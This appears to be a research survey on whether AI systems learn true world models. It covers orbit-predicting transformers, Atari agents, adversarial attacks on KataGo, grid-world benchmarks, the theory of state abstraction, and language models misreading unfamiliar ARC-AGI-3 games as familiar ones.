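In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

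They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer to predict each next position. On new solar systems its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. The researchers then gave it a new task. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and the sun

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already predicts orbits from masses, distances and velocities should need few examples to learn to calculate this force. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

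The researchers repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a predictor given the true masses and positions, it returned Newton's law, so the procedure was sound.

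This method, called an *inductive bias probe*, measures how a network extends a few examples of a new task, since a useful model of the environment should help it do that. The probe can miss information that the network contains, because further training may not draw on it. Vafa and colleagues prefer it because a conventional probe may find information that the network never uses.

Their tests with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Networks trained to predict legal moves from a record of play did badly when the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board. Yet the wrong boards often allowed the same next moves as the right ones. The original training tested only the next move, so it did little to make the networks distinguish boards with the same legal moves. The taxi network also represents intersections similarly when they allow the same turns.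 Beckmann and colleagues consider this partly useful, because if the network mistakes one such intersection for another, its next turn will probably still be legal.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the orbit result on two features of the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code, so the codes for neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly recovered the order of the bins, with an R² of 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without reliable positions, the network can't calculate a planet's distance from the sun, and so can't calculate the force.

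The other feature was the length of the record that the network used for each prediction. If **r**(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun at time t and M is the sun's mass, Newton's law gives approximately

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM **r**(t) / |**r**(t)|³

for a short time step Δt. The last two positions are enough to predict the next. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on a simpler data set, with one planet and ordinary numbers in place of bins. They added noise to the inputs during training, so that small errors would not build up when the network predicted many steps ahead.

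A network that used only the planet's last two positions encoded the forces almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. A network that used 100 positions encoded the forces less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9, but it encoded the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. It had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue the curve, and it predicted orbits better than the two-position network.

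These results show that a transformer can learn to represent gravitational force, so the failure in the earlier study doesn't apply to transformers in general. They are weaker evidence that a transformer would discover gravity without help. The researchers restricted the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and this left it little to use except the planet's position and recent movement.

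Kepler's model holds as long as every orbit is an ellipse, and by the standard of value equivalence it may be the better model for that task. It would become false if two heavy planets pulled each other off their ellipses. Liu and colleagues expect a network that has learned forces to do better in unfamiliar situations like this, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

### Atari games made easier

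The taxi and orbit networks learned to predict sequences, but agents trained by reward can have a similar weakness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found it in agents that play Atari video games. They took agents that had mastered a game and tested them on an easier version of it. Using easier versions matters because an agent could fail a harder one simply due to the added difficulty.

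In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and in the easier version the cars stand still. In Frostbite the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, which are lined up and motionless in the easier version. To check that the changes made the games easier, the researchers recruited about 130 people, each of whom practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. Average human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the new version had a different maze.

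The agents had trained on 200 million frames of each game. The most robust of the standard agents, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the others generally lost more. But IMPALA had started from such a high level that its average across a larger set of about 30 changed games remained above that of expert human players.

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and the game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents can learn to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Images highlighting the parts of the screen that affect an agent's choices didn't reveal the problem, because they marked the ball and both paddles.

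Blüml and colleagues tested this by freezing the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The ball moved as before, so a player who watched it would have done just as well, but the agents played worse. The opponent's paddle has the same role as the lamp in the hypothetical game. It moved with the ball throughout training, so the agents' rewards did not depend on telling the two apart.

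Most of these agents choose moves directly, without a separate component that predicts the next screen. Their failures show that a policy relied on the wrong cue, but not that the agent held a false theory. In Freeway, even reliance on a wrong cue is uncertain, since a network that has never seen a road full of stationary cars may choose poor moves simply because the picture is unfamiliar.

The comparison with people is also imperfect because people could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. Blüml and colleagues note that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, which makes the sizes of the drops hard to interpret.

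Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels were almost unaffected by changes of colour, and a version that uses decision trees lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Most changes to the way a game plays still caused large losses. Object lists therefore remove some shortcuts, but an agent can learn to follow the wrong paddle from coordinates just as easily as from pixels.

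### How amateurs can beat superhuman Go programs

Go programs can play far better than any person and still have weaknesses that an ordinary player could exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search to examine possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo considers before each move.

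The researchers trained an opponent by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home equipment, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

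The program that beats KataGo is otherwise a poor Go player, and amateurs can beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which the program then surrounds and captures. KataGo usually estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The method worked even when the researcher gave the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

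KataGo's search uses the actual rules of Go, so it correctly predicts the board after any sequence of moves. Its error is in how it values certain positions, so this isn't a false world model under the definition based on transition probabilities. Enough search would in principle correct the error by eventually reaching the capture. The opponent's win rate does fall as KataGo searches more, but even 10 million visits were often too few.

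In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against a newer version that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* By May 2024 KataGo had received more than twice as much of this special training, yet a new opponent using a larger ring won 56% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Another opponent, which didn't use a ring, beat a slightly older version in 91% of games at 512 visits. It induced KataGo to give up two stones as if it could recapture, in a position where a rule against repeating board positions forbids it.

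The researchers then alternated between training the defender and training the attacker for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly every attacker it had already faced. A newly trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, again by using a ring. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network to test whether KataGo's design was the cause. Ring attacks also beat that program, so the researchers suspect that the weakness comes from training a program only against itself.

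They conclude that the programs fail to represent ring shapes, a feature that "amateur humans easily learn". The evidence for some general gap is strong, because the rings look much the same to a person and a defence against one gave little protection against the next. But Wang and colleagues found clear differences in a few parts of one layer when they compared the network's activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, only one of which had a complete ring. Training on ring positions changed activity in the same parts. The network may therefore detect rings without having learned their consequences for the game.

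Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and that with much more training of this kind, attacks might take too many resources to be practical.

### Explore first, answer questions later

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to test an agent's world model more directly than a game score does in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. In their benchmark, AutumnBench, an agent first explores a small grid world with no goal or reward. It can reset the world at any time and decides when to stop exploring. It knows what kind of question will follow but not the exact question.

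The benchmark has 43 worlds with three tasks in each, for 129 tasks in all. In the first, the agent sees a sequence of screens with parts hidden and chooses the missing piece of the last screen from six options. In the second, a rule changes during play and the agent has to identify when. In the third, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement. Some worlds resemble Atari games, and others simulate things like plant growth or building a sandcastle.

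Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The human score was higher than every model's in every world and on every kind of question. For each task, the human score was the 80th percentile of 20 people's results, rather than a typical result, because many paid online participants make little effort. Each model had only one attempt.

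The participants' exploration may be more informative than their scores. People used the reset button in every world, while Claude never used it in 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. The similarity between the action sequences before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models, where 1 means identical. Repeating a sequence with one change is a good way to discover that one action's effect depends on another, as with the direction of the paint container in cd82. Warrier and colleagues think people were using resets to test hypotheses, but note that only an experiment controlling the use of resets could show whether this caused people's higher scores.

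The models' written reasoning contains more direct evidence of false world models. In the questions with hidden pieces, a model sometimes recognised that the new screens contradicted a rule it had inferred while exploring, but still used that rule to answer. An agent whose world model was only incomplete would have had no such rule to apply.

The three kinds of question differ in how well they separate errors in the world model from errors in planning. Choosing a missing piece requires little planning, so a wrong answer is fairly good evidence of a wrong or incomplete prediction. When a model fails to produce an arrangement, the cause may again be poor planning. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt, although people scored well above the models with every wording the researchers tried. The five models are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models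 would do.

### Winning levels without a general model

Agents can also make progress by exploring without learning general rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists StochasticGoose, at 12.58%, ahead of Blind Squirrel, which scored 6.71% and completed 13 levels of the contest's three private games. StochasticGoose predicted which actions would change the screen, and these predictions could carry over to new screens, but it didn't predict what the change would be or whether it would help.

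The third-place program, described in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025), learned nothing of this kind. As it plays, it builds a graph of each level, in which every different screen is a point and every action it has tried is an arrow from one screen to the next. If the current screen has an untried action, the program tries it, starting with clicks on patches of colour that look like buttons. Otherwise it takes the shortest known route to a screen with an untried action. It continues until it happens to complete the level.

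In full eight-hour runs, this method completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in three private and three public games. The official contest entry completed 12 private levels, fewer than the median of 16 in the later runs, because a programming error sometimes trapped it in a loop of restarts.

Rudakov and colleagues also compared results within a limit of 4,000 actions per game. Their program completed 10 private levels, an agent that pressed buttons at random completed 6, and the best language-model entry completed 5. That entry used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was already far from the strongest model available, to write code for playing the games.

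Unlike a false world model, the chart contains only transitions that the program has observed, and these remain true as long as the game shows its full state on the screen and involves no chance. But the chart doesn't cover screens the program hasn't visited, so it doesn't help on the next level. The method also fails when a level has too many possible screens, as it did from level 3 of ls20 and level 6 of ft09 onward.

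This kind of search also depends on being allowed many actions. The contest ranked entries by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 actions on a single game. ARC Prize's official tests have a cutoff at five times the human baseline, which leaves little room for such a search.

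## What makes a level of abstraction right or wrong

Rudakov and colleagues' program can't apply what it learns on one screen to another. To do that, an agent has to treat some screens as the same. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines a *state abstraction* as a function φ that maps each state s of the environment to a description φ(s). Several states can share a description, and the agent learns and acts using only the descriptions.

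How much an agent's description of its state can leave out depends on what the agent needs it for. In Abel's example, an agent has to reach the far end of a wide, empty hallway. If the hallway is 10 squares wide and 50 long, it has 500 states, but an agent that records only its distance along the hallway needs just 50 descriptions. An agent that always walks forward could use a single description for the whole hallway, but it could not predict when it would arrive.

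### What an abstraction has to preserve

The *action value* Q(s,a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts abstractions into five classes according to what states must have in common to share a description. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises what each class guarantees.

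| What states with the same description must have in common | Planning with the descriptions | Q-learning with the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| For every action, the reward and the chance of reaching each description | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| All action values, under every policy | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| All action values, under the best policy | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
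| The best action and its value | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy, but the estimated values may never settle |
| The best action | May find a worse policy | May settle on a worse policy |

Planning here means working out a policy from a model of how one description leads to another. Q-learning needs no such model. After each action, it moves its estimate of Q(φ(s),a) towards

r + γ max Q(φ(s′),a′),

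which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next.

The conditions get looser down the table, so an abstraction that meets one generally meets those below it. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) reports an exception. Suppose a policy presses a button only when a lamp is red, and the description omits the lamp because its colour affects nothing else. The description meets the condition in the top row, but two states with the same description can have different values under that policy. The exception concerns policies that react to irrelevant features, so the guarantees about the best policy still hold.

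Walsh and colleagues illustrate the lower rows with a small grid world. Each state consists of the agent's two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action raises the counter at a fixed cost, and another changes the colour at a cost that depends on the current colour. To preserve all action values under the best policy, the agent must record the colour but can ignore the counter. To preserve only the best action and its value, it can ignore both, because changing the colour is never worthwhile. If the colour and the counter each have ten possible values, every square of the grid has 100 states. The first abstraction reduces these to ten, and the second to one. An abstraction that preserves the best action but not its value can also drop one of the coordinates, but planning with it produces a worse policy.

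Preserving the best action in every state isn't enough to make an abstraction right. An example simplified from *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) shows the problem. An agent twice chooses between buttons A and B. On the first press, A gives no reward and leads to a red room, while B gives a reward of 1 and leads to a blue room. On the second press, B gives 3 in the red room and 1 in the blue room, and A gives nothing in either.

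The best plan is A and then B, for a total reward of 3. B is the best button in both of the possible second rooms, so an agent that preserves only best actions can describe both as "second room". The two buttons in the first room then seem to lead to the same place, and B gives 1 more reward, so the agent learns to press B twice and earns 2. With these descriptions, the agent can represent the best policy but can't learn it. Jong and Stone credit this distinction to Andrew McCallum's 1995 work.

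Researchers sometimes judge the descriptions they give to a language model by a standard that isn't in the table. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) counts a description as sufficient if one particular agent with a fixed policy performs well with it, even if the description doesn't preserve the environment's transitions. This standard is practical when nobody knows the transition probabilities, but a description that meets it may not suit another agent.

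### Merging states that are nearly the same

Exact matches are rare. With a discount, for example, standing one square from an exit is worth slightly more than standing two squares from it. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, calculated how much an agent can lose by merging states that are only similar. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that two states share a description only if each action's value under the best policy differs between them by at most ε. If the agent follows the best policy for its descriptions, its expected return is below the best possible by at most

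2ε / (1 − γ)².

The first step of the proof is to show that action values calculated from the descriptions differ from the true ones by at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent may therefore overrate one action and underrate another by that amount, so it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value on a single choice. Summing this discounted loss over all future steps gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. If ε is 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 of that. If ε is 0.05, the bound on the loss is 10, which guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.99, returns can be as high as 100, but the bound is useless at ε = 0.005. The guarantee is therefore useful only for very small differences, especially when an agent plans far ahead. This is the worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

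*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that describe a state with yes-or-no facts, such as "has key". Choosing which facts to record then means choosing an abstraction.

### Too coarse, too fine and misplaced

Suppose a door opens only for a key of the matching shape, and half of all keys match. Trying a matching key gives a reward of 1, trying any other key gives −1, and walking away gives 0. An agent that records whether the shapes match tries the matching keys and walks away otherwise, so its average reward is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. An agent that records only "has key" can't treat the two kinds of key differently. It averages ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0 if it always tries the door, and 0 if it always walks away. Its description is *too coarse*, and more practice or planning can't raise its average above 0.

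In a game without chance, an agent can sometimes detect this error. If the same action under the same description opens the door once and fails the next time, the description must be missing something. The agent sees this difference only if it happens to try both kinds of key.

A description that is *too fine* separates states that the agent could safely treat as the same. The extreme case is recording the whole screen. An ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, each in one of 16 colours, so it could show 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ different pictures, a number with 4,933 digits. A game uses only a tiny fraction of them, but a small irrelevant detail is enough to stop pictures from repeating. In the preview games, a bar showed how many steps remained before the level restarted. If the small door game had a bar like this with 50 settings, its ten states would become 500 pictures. A player who moved right and then left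 would return to the same square but see a new picture, because the bar would be two steps shorter.

Rudakov and colleagues' program looks for such bars and masks them before it compares screens, which greatly reduces the number of states it has to explore. But the bar becomes relevant from level 2 of ls20. The player can then pick up pellets that restore steps, and whether a detour to a pellet is worthwhile depends on how many steps remain.

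The right level of detail also depends on how much experience the agent has. If a description sorts states into ten groups, 100 observations give an average of ten per group, but with 1,000 groups, most have none. A coarser description gives the agent more observations to average but mixes states that behave differently. An agent that has taken only 50 actions may therefore do better with a description that would be too coarse after 5,000. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) presents a method that uses statistical tests to make this trade-off.

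A *misplaced* description has a reasonable amount of detail but records the wrong features of the scene. Suppose the keys come in two shapes and two colours, and colour has no effect on whether a key fits. An agent that records colour has as many descriptions as one that records shape, but it earns 0 on average instead of 0.5. It treats keys of the same colour as alike even when their shapes differ, and it treats keys of the same shape as different when their colours differ. Recording more shades of colour would only give it more descriptions to learn about.

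The same mistake can occur when an agent divides a picture into objects. Rudakov and colleagues' program treats each connected patch of a single colour as an object. This rule would split a key with a red handle and blue teeth into two objects, and join a grey key to a grey wall touching it. A language model may make a similar mistake by misidentifying objects in an unfamiliar game as pieces from a familiar one.

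The rule about patches is still useful in many games. In games controlled by clicks, it reduces 4,096 possible clicks to one per patch. An agent that acted at random won three levels across the three public preview games within 4,000 actions per game. When the researchers had it choose among patches, it won five levels of vc33 and two of ft09. Their full method did best on vc33 and as66, where the most noticeable patches were usually the ones that had an effect.

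### Why a good abstraction can fail on the next level

In the preview version of ls20, the player changes the shape of a key so that it opens the exit door. From level 3 onward, the key's colour matters too. An agent that records the key's shape but not its colour has a description that is good for level 1 but too coarse for level 3.

The theory allows this because every condition in the table refers to one particular environment. If colour doesn't matter in level 1, an abstraction that ignores it can meet even the strictest condition there. That doesn't guarantee that the abstraction will meet the same condition in an environment where colour matters. A large training set has the same limitation for any feature that matters in none of its tasks.

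Walsh and colleagues proposed a cautious algorithm for carrying an abstraction from old tasks to new ones. It finds which features matter in each old task and keeps every feature that mattered in at least one. They warn that it may still omit an important feature if there are few old tasks or the new task is unusual. For example, if a feature matters in a tenth of all tasks, the chance that it matters in none of five randomly chosen tasks is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 30 tasks, the chance falls to about 4%.

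The problem is worse because a game's levels aren't a random sample. *ARC-AGI-3* required several mechanics in every game and avoided games that only made a single mechanic bigger or harder. A player should therefore expect later levels to depend on features that had no effect in level 1.

A feature can also become important partway through a task. Jong and Stone studied a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and take them to one of four destinations. The destination doesn't affect the best route to the passenger, but the taxi needs it once the passenger is on board. The passenger is still waiting in 400 of the simulation's 500 states, and ignoring the destination reduces those 400 to 100 descriptions. An agent that practised only collecting passengers would have no reason to record destinations.

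Ignoring the destination can cause problems even while the passenger is waiting. A ride to a distant stop earns less total reward than a ride to a near one, so the abstraction preserves the best action but not its value, and it belongs in the bottom row of the table. Jong and Stone therefore placed the abstraction inside an *option*, a multi-step action with its own policy and rules for where it can start and when it ends. The agent could learn when to use the option just as it learned when to use any other action, and could avoid it where ignoring the destination caused problems.

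### Abstraction over time

Options are abstractions over time that let an agent choose "go to the doorway" once instead of choosing every step. They can shorten a search or make it much longer.

*The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) tested this on a grid of four connected rooms with a goal in the last one. An agent given four options from the start, each following the best route to a doorway, learned more slowly than an agent that could only move one square at a time. Until the agent with options first reached the goal, it had no reward to guide it, so it explored at random. Each option it chose took it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. With four ordinary moves and up to four options to choose from, the chance of making five choices in a row without an option is about one in 30, and most such sequences miss the goal.

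The options did help when the researchers introduced them after 20 rounds of learning, or made them unavailable in the room with the goal. The agent could then use them to cross the other rooms without the options pulling it away from the goal.

In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) proved that in some environments, adding fixed sequences of actions makes learning harder. One of their measures of difficulty is the number of available actions multiplied by the average length of the shortest solution. With four actions and an average shortest solution of ten steps, the difficulty is 40. Adding one fixed sequence gives the agent five actions, so by this measure it helps only if it reduces the average to fewer than eight steps, counting each use of the sequence as one step.

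### From a wrong abstraction to a false model

An abstraction determines what an agent records, and a world model determines what it predicts from that record. For example, an agent might record whether it has a key and predict that a key opens the door. That prediction is false if some keys don't fit. The description "has key" can be a poor one, but it can't be false because it doesn't predict anything.

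An agent can have the wrong level of abstraction without having a false model, or the reverse. If it records only "has key" and expects the door to open half the time, it is right about the odds but still can't earn more than 0. In the lamp game, a player who recorded the lamp's position but thought A meant "right" had a suitable description and a false model. One press in level 2 gave this player enough information to find the correct rule.

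A player who had not recorded the lamp could not have found that rule. After seeing the piece move left, this player might decide that A now means "left", which fits level 2 but fails when the lamp moves back. The correct rule depends on the lamp, which is missing from the player's description, so any simple rule about A will be wrong in some levels.

In the key example, the cause is an average. When several states share a description, a model based on descriptions has to make one prediction for all of them. Abel calculates the chance of reaching a new description d′ from a description d as

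P(d′|d,a) = Σ w(s) P(d′|s,a),

where the sum covers every state s with description d, and the weights w(s) add up to 1. For an agent that learns from experience, the weights depend on how often it has been in each state. If every key in level 1 matches the door, the agent has only seen matching keys, and it learns that a key opens the door with probability 1. If half the keys in level 2 match, the correct average is 0.5, even though the rule for opening doors hasn't changed.

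The agent now has a false world model because its description left out the shape of the key. More practice on level 1 would only make the agent more confident in that model.

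## New games mistaken for familiar ones

A language model's training data covers many existing games, including their rules and the names of their pieces, so the model may label objects in a new game as a "paddle", a "ball" and "bricks" before it has pressed a button. These words are abstractions that carry predictions, such as that the ball will break the bricks. A model that uses them can therefore start the game with a false world model.

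### From a resemblance to a theory

In the runs that ARC Prize analysed in May 2026, the models compared the new games to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and Boulder Dash, among others. They also mentioned CoinRun and MiniGrid, two test environments for reinforcement learning.

All three cases that ARC Prize describes come from GPT-5.5. In cd82, the player recreates a picture using a container of paint. The model compared this to falling sand and to Flood-It, a puzzle in which the player recolours a growing patch until it fills the board. Both cd82 and Flood-It involve spreading colour, but a player who treated cd82 as Flood-It would try to make the whole canvas one colour, and would have no reason to look at the target picture or at which way the container faced.

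GPT-5.5 misidentified the game ls20 as Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In ls20, the player has to alter a key until it opens a door. GPT-5.5 scored 0% on the game.

In ar25, objects move as mirror images of each other. The model stated this correctly but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi as comparisons, without settling on one. The mirror effect was the main rule of the first level, so working out which game ar25 resembled would have added little.

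Testing a wrong theory sharply lowers a model's score on ARC-AGI-3. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, and a model spends 30 testing the rules of Breakout before it starts to play as efficiently as a person. It takes 50 actions and scores (20/50)², or 16%. If it spends 90 actions on Breakout, it reaches the cutoff of 100 before it can finish.

The designers required every game to be new, but a new game could still resemble a familiar one. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test of whether two games in the set were different enough. If a single program could solve both, and was less than about half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This test compares what a player has to do, so a game with new rules could pass it and still look like an early arcade game, because a coarse grid of coloured blocks looks a lot like one whatever its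 rules are.

### What prior knowledge is worth

People also depend on familiar appearances. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues removed familiar cues from a video game and found that people became much slower at it. In an ordinary game, players expect to climb ladders and avoid spikes, so they can skip many experiments. Players who see only patterned squares have to touch each one to find out what it does.

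*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) applied this idea to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model scored moments from an agent's past experience to determine which ones the agent should train on again. The researchers changed the pictures the model saw, either by drawing keys as lava and doors as boxes or by covering every object in an abstract pattern. The agent learned fastest when the model saw the original pictures. The agent's own view of the game stayed the same throughout, so the difference came from the model's scores, which were more useful when objects had their usual appearance.

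Analogies to things outside the game are common even among players who win. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They compared 144 successful human runs with 119 successful runs by language models in specialised harnesses. People drew such an analogy in 37 runs (26%), and models did so in 26 (22%).

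One model compared lf52 to peg solitaire, and another interpreted ft09 as Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. A person playing bp35 took one object for a teleporting pipe from the Mario games, but gave up the idea after trying to use it and getting a result that didn't fit. Liu and colleagues left out unsuccessful runs, so their figures can't show whether analogies make a win more likely, only that a player can still win after drawing a wrong one.

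People and models both sometimes identified a mechanic before they had seen it operate. People did this for 4.0% of the mechanics that could be compared, and five combinations of model and harness did it for 7.3% to 11.3%. This is consistent with prior knowledge helping players predict how a game works. The models' rates may be higher partly because they put more into words.

A model may also have prior knowledge of the test itself. In the first two ARC-AGI tests, a model receives each coloured grid as an array of numbers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) quotes reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of these puzzles, where the model called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. A model that matched the ten colours to the ten digits at random would get both right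 about once in 90 tries.

Chollet and colleagues conclude that Gemini's training data included a lot of ARC material, though they don't know whether Google intended this. They believe this material helps models solve the puzzles but can't say by how much. Gemini had recognised the right test, so the description it borrowed was correct. Even so, a high score on such a puzzle is weaker evidence that the model can work out something new.

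### Familiar puzzles under other names

Researchers can measure how much a model depends on familiar words by changing the words and keeping the rules the same. They have often done this with Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the player moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of all the actions and relations with uninformative ones. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it uses only the rules.

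In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the actions and relations in 40 Blocksworld problems and tested Qwen 2.5-72B, already an old model. It solved 27 problems with the original names, 25 with a quarter of them changed, 19 with half, 15 with three-quarters and 16 with all. The problems needed the same moves throughout, so the drop came from the names. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained badly written or impossible moves. With only 40 problems, the overall fall is more reliable than the small differences between neighbouring steps.

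Newer models depend much less on names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld, with up to 477 blocks, and the box-pushing game Sokoban. They then replaced all the names, including those of the objects, with random strings.

| Model or program | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
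|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Random strings didn't always hide what the puzzle was. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other kinds of problem from the structure of their rules, but it never identified the remaining four. Recognition doesn't seem to be the main reason for its success, because with random names it solved a net seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the recognised kinds and from 141 to 134 on the others. But it did far more reasoning when the names were random, so ordinary names still reduced the reasoning it needed.

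Models in the May analysis mentioned Sokoban while playing games that were not Sokoban, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the real Sokoban in a planning problem with every name removed. A planning problem comes with a complete written list of its rules, which a model can compare with the rules it knows. An ARC-AGI-3 player starts with only a picture and has to discover each rule by acting.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

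A model that repeats a solution it remembers will still be correct if researchers change only the names in a familiar task, but it will get the wrong answer if they change a rule.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks with altered rules. In one, the models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because 7 and 5 make twelve, which is one nine and three left over. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, or a chess opening with the knights and bishops swapped.

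A model might fail such a task because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also gave the models easier questions that depend on the same rule, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). On most tasks, the models did better than chance under the altered rules but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual rules.

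Those models are long out of date, but *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between well-known and altered scientific laws in nine newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. Each model received a description of a scientific system and four observations, and had to find the formula behind them. With 20 well-known laws, the models found the exact formula in 58.6% of attempts on average. The researchers then altered each law, for instance by changing an exponent or making two quantities interact, and no model found any of the altered formulas.

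Familiarity may not account for all of this drop, because some of the alterations also made the formulas more complicated. A second set of laws helps to separate the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues took these from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them. Success still fell from 21.3% on the original laws to 8.9% on the altered ones, which suggests that the altered laws were harder in themselves. But the models did worse on altered famous laws than on altered new ones, as they would if remembering the famous law got in the way. The two sets may differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

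When the models could choose their own experiments, the top score rose only slightly, to 16.7% on the altered new laws and 1.7% on the altered famous ones.

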